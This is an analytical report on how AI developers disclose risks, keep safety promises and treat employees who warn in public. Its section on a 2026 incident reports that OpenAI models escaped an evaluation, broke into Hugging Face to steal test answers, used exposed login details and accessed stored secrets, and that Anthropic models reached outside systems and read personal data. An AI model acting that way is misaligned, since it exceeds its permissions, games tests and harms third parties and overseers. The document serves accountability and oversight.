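Counts of published documents leave out research that companies decided not to publish. In December 2025, WIRED reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in the previous months, partly because they thought the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team faced a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI.

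OpenAI rejected the criticism. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, it has to work on solutions as well as publish research. A spokesman said the team's work was rigorous and covered possible disruption as well as benefits.

The two accounts can both be true. A company can sincerely prefer publishing solutions over bad news, but the public will learn much the same about jobs as if the company had suppressed the bad news. WIRED relied on four unnamed people, and outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI held back strong or weak findings without seeing the unpublished drafts. Still, the dispute shows why economists whom a developer employs or selects can't be the public's main source on AI and employment.

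Investor documents are a useful check because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important. American companies list the main threats to their business in an annual filing called a 10-K. A 2025 study of these filings, cited by Saeri and colleagues, found that companies increasingly mention AI risks, but mostly legal and competitive ones. A committee that advises the US securities regulator called AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent".

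That pattern follows from the purpose of the documents. A 10-K describes what might hurt shareholders, so lost jobs appear in it only if they could hurt the company too. The same limit applies to a prospectus, which a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's planned warning to investors about catastrophic risks is unusual because the danger to everyone is also a danger to shareholders. The public could still learn little from it about how likely Anthropic thinks the danger is, because a prospectus normally lists risks without probabilities.

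### Who knew about the Hugging Face intrusion, and when

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a rare case in which outsiders can compare what a developer's staff knew with what the public had heard. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of its product safeguards switched off. The models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The table draws on the two companies' statements and on Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an account of the technical report OpenAI later published.

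| Date in 2026 | What people inside the companies knew | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board | No announcement |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and the staff on duty let the test continue | No announcement |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion | On 16 July Hugging Face announced an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
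| 19 July | OpenAI's agents broke into some of OpenAI's own internal systems | No announcement |
| 21 July | OpenAI had traced the attack to its own models | OpenAI said so, and called the incident unprecedented |
| 28 July | OpenAI's review had found that the models also used exposed login details on other services | OpenAI disclosed this |
| 26 August | | OpenAI published its technical report, including the early signs and the break-in at its own systems |

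Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack to the public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish, but the company did not yet know which model was responsible, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the attack was sophisticated enough to make the company suspect a frontier developer, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026). He added that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

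In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity, without giving a date. It did not disclose that staff had seen agents break the rules about eight weeks earlier, or that an alert had gone off in June. In August, the company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signs could have prompted a faster response. The August report also revealed more damage. The agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and, inside OpenAI, had gained access to 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

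OpenAI deserves credit for much of what it did next. It named its models five days after Hugging Face's announcement, and it asked METR, the security company CrowdStrike and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research to examine what had happened. It also published findings that reflected badly on its methods. One, which outsiders could hardly have discovered themselves, was evidence that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for getting around broken tools by improper means.

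The case also shows that the usual documents can miss models used only inside a company. According to Axios, a research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible, and OpenAI said it had never intended to release it. System cards accompany released models, the Transparency Index covers each company's main product, and the Agent Index covers only agents that the public can use. A developer could therefore do well on all three without mentioning its most dangerous system. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to filling this gap because they include some models that only its staff use.

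The day before its Hugging Face statement, OpenAI had disclosed a separate escape by another unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during tests. Either their staff had known and kept quiet, or nobody had looked carefully until Hugging Face's case gave them a reason to. In both cases, the public depended on one victim noticing the attack and choosing to talk about it.

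### How to tell whether the public hears enough

None of these counts can show whether companies tell the public enough, because nobody outside the companies knows how much there is to tell. IBM could score 95 and still withhold its most important finding. The missing evidence is a comparison of a developer's internal records with what it published at the time.

Investigators may get such records for one incident. In August the attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face intrusion, and other states have asked the company to preserve documents. The METR staff who work inside Anthropic could provide something more valuable by regularly comparing internal findings with what the public is told, without waiting for a serious incident. The developers' case would be much stronger if those staff reported over several years that serious findings reached the public promptly,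 and much weaker if they reported repeated cases like the June alert.

On accidents and misuse, the public most needs to know the total number of incidents. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but the individual reports are confidential. Published totals, even without the companies' names, would help show whether the summer of 2026 was exceptional. On jobs, secrecy is only part of the problem, because a company may never have collected the relevant facts. To study the effects on jobs, independent economists would need data on how businesses use the models and a contract that lets them publish results the developer dislikes.

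People would also have to agree on what counts as enough disclosure. American securities law offers a possible model, since it requires companies to disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. The public equivalent would be facts that could reasonably have changed what someone outside the company did. The June alert is a hard case under that standard. OpenAI's staff probably could not have warned Hugging Face specifically, because nothing suggests they knew where the agents would go next. But they knew that agents were reaching the internet without permission, and any company that runs servers might have wanted to know that.

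## Whether companies have acted on their own warnings

A company's warnings about a danger are more believable if it gives something up to reduce that danger, for instance by delaying a product or turning away a customer. Anthropic did this with its first Claude chatbot. It finished training the chatbot in the summer of 2022, but Amodei chose to keep testing it instead of releasing it, because he didn't want to set off a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. According to TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic*, the choice probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

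Since 2023 developers have also made promises, first to governments and then in their own safety frameworks. Outsiders can therefore compare what the companies promised with what they did.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test models before release, share information about dangers, protect models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

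Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the 16 signatories had kept their commitments. The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

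The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted what the first group was already doing. If so, the high scores are weak evidence that the promises changed the companies' behaviour.

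The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none scored more than two-thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. Only the lower figure fits these scores, because eleven zeros and five scores of at most two-thirds can't average more than 21 per cent.

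A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had agreed to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason not to describe their defences against theft. But secrecy is a poor excuse for the low average score, 34 per cent, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a reward can't encourage reports unless people know about it.

The companies averaged a score of 92 per cent on helping people recognise AI-made sound and images, but many earned full marks because they didn't make models that produce either. All 16 had described what their models can do, which also helps to promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company could show that it had supported efforts to help citizens understand AI, the promise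 closest to giving the public a say.

The White House never set up a way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that in future companies should publish a report six months after signing, explaining what they have changed and what they would have done anyway. Without the second part, a company could get credit for work it already planned to do.

### Pledges to stop

Some safety frameworks contained a more demanding promise, to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The table compares each company's first framework with its position by summer 2026.

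| Company | What the first framework promised | Position by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities | Delay a highly capable model until there is a strong case that it is safe, but only with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one |
| OpenAI | December 2023: release nothing still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and stop developing anything still rated "critical" | Still promises to pause at "critical", but may adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
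| Google DeepMind | May 2024: if a model reached a threshold before protections were ready, put release or development on hold, or add other protections | Has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, in the index reviewers' judgement |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model rated "critical", and don't release one rated "high" | Has also retreated from pausing, according to the reviewers, who add that its board has no power over releases |

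Anthropic's first pledge was the clearest of the four, so the company had the most room to weaken it. Google DeepMind had always left itself an alternative to stopping.

The companies' main reason is that a company that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals. The reviewers reply that if each developer may relax its rules when others do, all of them have an incentive to lower their standards together. A pledge that lapses when a competitor gets close is weakest in a tight race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners and the public most needs it.

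A company can also drop a promise before it falls due. Anthropic sorted its protections into levels, and in 2023 it promised to define the fourth level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had already removed the promise. Its policy set out which abilities would call for the fourth level, but not the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but its main list of revisions didn't mention it.

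In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) makes a respectable argument for revising promises. He expects that a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades to develop, and he would rather have companies publish rough commitments early, find out what is wrong with them and improve them. He suggests that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually answer the questions they leave open.

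By that standard, the developers have made some progress. Five of the companies in the index have published and updated fuller frameworks, and Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment and models that only its own staff use. But after almost three years of revision, the reviewers still found few numerical thresholds. Dropping a commitment to pause is also different from correcting a rough draft, because it changes what the company will do when the danger arrives. Still, an honest weak promise is better than a strong one that the company would break, and readers can now see that they shouldn't count on any developer to stop alone.

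### How the index grades companies, and who publishes it

For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence goes up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. The indicators had no fixed weights, and the published grades are averages of the experts' judgements.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
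|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower grades than in the winter of 2025, and only Meta got a higher one. The companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed humans. Yet the heads of the three top-ranked companies have warned most prominently about the danger from such AI. The reviewers also found that no company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and that almost none had let independent experts review their safety tests.

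The Future of Life Institute is a party to the dispute, since it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's statement calling for that ban. The institute also chose the reviewers, including Stuart Russell, who signed that statement, and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. Reviewers less worried about extinction would probably have given higher marks, especially for existential safety. The finding about pause pledges depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old frameworks with the new ones.

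The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. But Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use, because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Few companies have lost business so directly by acting on a warning. Anthropic's restrictions offered limited protection, however. When journalists asked Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He maintained that the use didn't cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

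### The slowdowns of 2026

By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, according to the Future of Life Institute. Their conditions were that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time, on terms everyone could verify. That month more than 1,200 of the developers' employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for tools that could slow AI development.

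Amodei borrowed the phrase for his essay of 12 September. By pacing, he means giving companies enough time to make models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, while training continues. He proposed placing evaluators inside every frontier company, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes from the company's October prospectus that Anthropic did not intend to do the rest alone.

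The companies' record that September was mixed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic soon followed with Claude Opus 5.5, although Amodei had just called for a slowdown, as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. But OpenAI held back another model at the end of the month after it did badly in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI also says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a drive to secure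 its systems, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports.

On 30 November Anthropic went further than its September commitment. It announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new model to help make later ones more capable, though it could use the model for safety work immediately. The company had also paused new frontier releases until it got better at spotting misuse. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

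A few hours later Altman and Brockman published a statement saying OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that a developer would have to show its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, starting with whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

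OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It will publish its own figures, which is a real disclosure because competitors can learn from them. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that outsiders can't check the figures and that OpenAI's chief scientist admits they are hard to compare between companies. Altman and Brockman also did not propose where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Anthropic's announcement is easier to test because it includes dates and a number of days.

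Google made no comparable announcement. It released four Gemini 4 models that autumn, the last on 18 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, Google manager Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the danger Amodei most wants to slow.

### What six weeks is worth

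Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is 46 per cent of the longest lead that one American company usually has over another, and 12 to 23 per cent of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese developers. A company that lost six weeks could easily lose first place in America while keeping most of its lead over China.

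These percentages are upper estimates of the damage because they assume that Anthropic loses six weeks of progress. It is continuing research on a smaller scale, which Amodei concedes will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. The company also has other recent models to improve. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

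The 14-day wait holds Anthropic back less than it seems to, for a similar reason. During the wait, its researchers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only two weeks of the extra help the new one would have given them. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait than his own company's, 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

The delay should also be compared with how fast Anthropic is moving. On 5 November, METR published a rough estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI's help with research, also with great uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that some of the apparent gain may not be real, because METR relied on tasks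 that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest model made them 12 times as productive.

Suppose, generously, that Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year and worked at its new speed for the other 46. The table shows how many years of progress at the old speed it would still make, and how long it would have to stop each year to bring its average back down to the old speed.

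| Speed compared with before | Progress in a full year | Progress with a six-week stop | Stop needed to return to the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (METR's low figure) | 1.3 years | 1.15 years | 12 weeks |
| 2 times (central estimate) | 2 years | 1.77 years | 26 weeks |
| 3 times (high figure) | 3 years | 2.65 years | 35 weeks |

Even on METR's lowest figure, Anthropic would still be moving faster than it did before October 2025 if it stopped completely for six weeks. The delay is a large concession to competitors, but it does little to slow AI. Six weeks is 6 to 12 per cent of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for safety work.

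The movement of staff is harder to judge. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the people it has moved or is moving are perhaps 3 per cent of its staff. Most employees don't do research, so the share of its researchers must be higher. Computing power gives a better idea of priorities. In a sample week in July, 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. If it published the equivalent figure for a week in December, outsiders could see whether its priorities had changed since Amodei's first essay.

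### Whether anyone can check

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a reader asked whether it was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend several weeks refining them anyway, in which case it would be presenting an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. This is plausible because three models finished training between July and October, but that doesn't show it happened.

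Another reader replied that faking such a public promise would be egregious and that someone on staff would expose it. That is some protection, but it depends on employees feeling free to speak. The law offers more protection, because Anthropic has sold shares to the public since 19 November and investors could sue if its chief executive had misled them about something as important as the next model.

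Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, according to a Reuters story that NDTV carried as *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It said it did this to strengthen protection against theft of its weights and intellectual property. In the November essay, Amodei gave security and alignment as the main reasons and dated the delay from November to January. The prospectus and the essay may describe a single delay that the company had already planned in October, or two in a row.

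If there was only one delay, the November announcement contained less news than the headlines suggested, and the delay's original purpose was partly commercial, since any company wants to protect its product from theft. Anthropic probably didn't invent the delay for the essay, because it had already described the plan in a legal document, where it also warned that pausing could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Its shares still rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, though nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay.

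The prospectus contains better evidence that Anthropic changes course after its own failures. During security tests, four of its models reached real outside systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, used it to take control of a stranger's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some of its security tests and paused its riskier training environments. It says the pretraining delay was not a response to any incident.

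METR's staff inside Anthropic could settle most of the argument about the delay by reporting when the company had originally planned to begin pretraining and how it has used the computers reserved for that work since November. Amodei's account of the delay is accurate if the computers have been running safety research, but the critics on LessWrong are largely right if the company has used them to improve models that had already finished pretraining.

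However, METR's November review shows how an outside check can fall short. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, under terms that differ from those for METR's staff inside the company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the findings harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to withhold technical details, but it wouldn't justify withholding the dates of a delay, since a competitor couldn't learn how to build a model from them.

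A harder test of Anthropic's willingness to act is its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the review shows Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. In early November McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stands. If Anthropic agrees with Cotra, its framework calls for stronger protections. If it disagrees, it will have to explain why a roughly twofold speed-up doesn't count, and outsiders will be able to judge the explanation.

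Amodei hasn't published the standard Anthropic has to meet before it ends the delay. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January and the standard is still unpublished, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it met the standard.

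## What happens to employees who warn in public

The LessWrong reader who doubted that Anthropic would fake its training delay expected its staff to expose a lie. Employees are also the public's best source on much else that developers don't publish, but only if they can speak safely. Since 2020, several have left or lost their jobs after raising concerns, and their employers have often disputed the reason.

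### Departures and secrecy terms before 2026

Timnit Gebru, who later founded DAIR, led Google's research on the ethics of AI with Margaret Mitchell until December 2020. Google told Gebru to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless the company met conditions such as telling her who had reviewed the paper. Google said that it was accepting her resignation immediately and that the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru says Google fired her. Two months later, the company dismissed Mitchell, saying she had taken confidential files.

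OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company accused them of leaking. Aschenbrenner says this was a pretext and that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board.

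Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit the same month because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. OpenAI required departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI withdrew the terms after journalists reported them, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

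The terms dated from at least 2019 and barred people who signed them from even mentioning them. So for about five years, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee kept quiet because they were content or because they wanted to protect their savings.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They made four requests of developers:

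1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

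OpenAI had already conceded part of the first request. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept because it would let employees decide when the other routes had failed.

Others left on better terms. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that by August, Kokotajlo counted only about 16 people remaining of some 30 who had worked on the long-term dangers of AI. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

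Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on preparing for human-level AI, left that October after more than six years. He said the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish, and that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype. According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, OpenAI disbanded his team but wished him well and offered him funding, computing power and early access to models. He hesitated to accept because the help might compromise his independence, or appear to.

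### Resignations from Anthropic

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. The following month two researchers resigned with public warnings. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and Sharma left Anthropic to study poetry, complaining of constant pressure to "set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026).

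Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September reached a far larger audience. He had researched model training for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

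Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no stake in exaggerating what its models could do. He still owned shares in OpenAI. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. His warning was a prediction about incentives that outsiders could assess for themselves.

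Outsiders had a harder time judging his claim that the people building AI privately fear it. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, publicly confirmed it. He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nobody has reported that Anthropic punished either man.

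Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) presents it as one of the industry's responses to that month's alarm. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, joined the evaluators at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck.

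### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. One of the newspaper's reporters then named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research while they investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Both had campaigned to preserve monitorability, the ability to read a model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three wrote that Wang had coined the term "pacing" and that "Pacing the Frontier" had adopted it.

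The table gives their side, from their posts and letter, as reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
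|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Jasmine Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for work, could not get it removed, and told the executive when she opened a sensitive message by accident |

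Korbak believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI says all three repeatedly broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with the outside evaluator. On 9 October it added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that their letter did not mention, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

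Privacy is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't explain withholding them from the people concerned. Balesni invited OpenAI to send the three researchers its specific allegations. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that the company did not say whether it had told them about the further breach. OpenAI may have good legal reasons to say little. It may also have learned from Aschenbrenner's case, where Zvi argues that telling him exactly what he had done wrong made the company look worse.

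Before his dismissal, Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad to be allowed to say so. OpenAI had evidently tolerated his public criticism for some time, which is some evidence for its account. But managers may have lost patience once he was helping outsiders examine the company's worst incident.

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's main requests to go ahead with embedding outside evaluators, preserve monitorability and support open discussion with outside researchers. The letter also urged the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Publishing those rules would take little effort, and the remaining staff would learn more from them than from another assurance. Evaluators inside a company depend on employees to answer their questions, and employees who aren't sure which answers could end their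 careers will probably say less.

### The author of the safety reports resigns

David Robinson published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 frontier releases and helped draft the company's safety framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Developers cite such documents as evidence that they are careful, so his view that OpenAI was not being careful enough carries particular weight.

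Robinson objected to the company's practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models improve. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning, and thought the incentive to do so would have to come from outside. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own.

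OpenAI replied that it was strengthening security and outside evaluation, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It held one back in late September. Robinson would presumably answer that OpenAI found the problem only after building the model, but the decision shows that its safety tests could still stop a launch.

### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October, Bengio (2026) published an open letter in Transformer telling researchers who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He addressed it to people he had trained and people who had trained on his work, and admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. After Anthropic's share sale had made many of its staff rich, he urged them in a CBS News interview, *We're racing towards huge dangers*, to look honestly at the consequences of their work.

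Brundage argued for staying at OpenAI even as he left in 2024. He thought people should still join if they took seriously how their words and actions would shape its culture. Kokotajlo's account of the company that year supports him in one respect. Kokotajlo warned that which views seem reasonable inside a company depends on what most colleagues think and on the incentives they face. If the most worried people leave, their former colleagues will find it easier to agree that winning the race is good for humanity.

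Employees' work matters more than whether they stay. An engineer who improves a model's abilities speeds up the race that Bengio wants to slow, whatever they say at meetings. The METR investigation, however, needed someone inside OpenAI who knew the systems and wanted outsiders to understand them. People doing that kind of work have the strongest reason to stay, but the dismissals gave them reason to doubt that they would be allowed to stay.

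### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower law protects private-sector employees only when they report illegal conduct, though Sayidali and her co-authors note that New York is an exception among the states. A federal law also protects reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, but only from government employees. Most AI warnings concern legal conduct, and Hubinger, Coxon and Robinson did not accuse anyone of breaking a law.

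Three newer measures deal with AI more directly.

| Measure | Status | Which reports it covers | Who may receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk, or a breach of the act, reported by staff who work on critical safety risks | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state attorney general and federal authorities |
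| EU whistleblower directive, as extended by the AI Act | In force | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer and public authorities; the public only in limited cases, such as imminent danger |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Still pending in early November 2026 | Breaches of federal law on AI, security weaknesses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The employer, Congress and the Justice Department |

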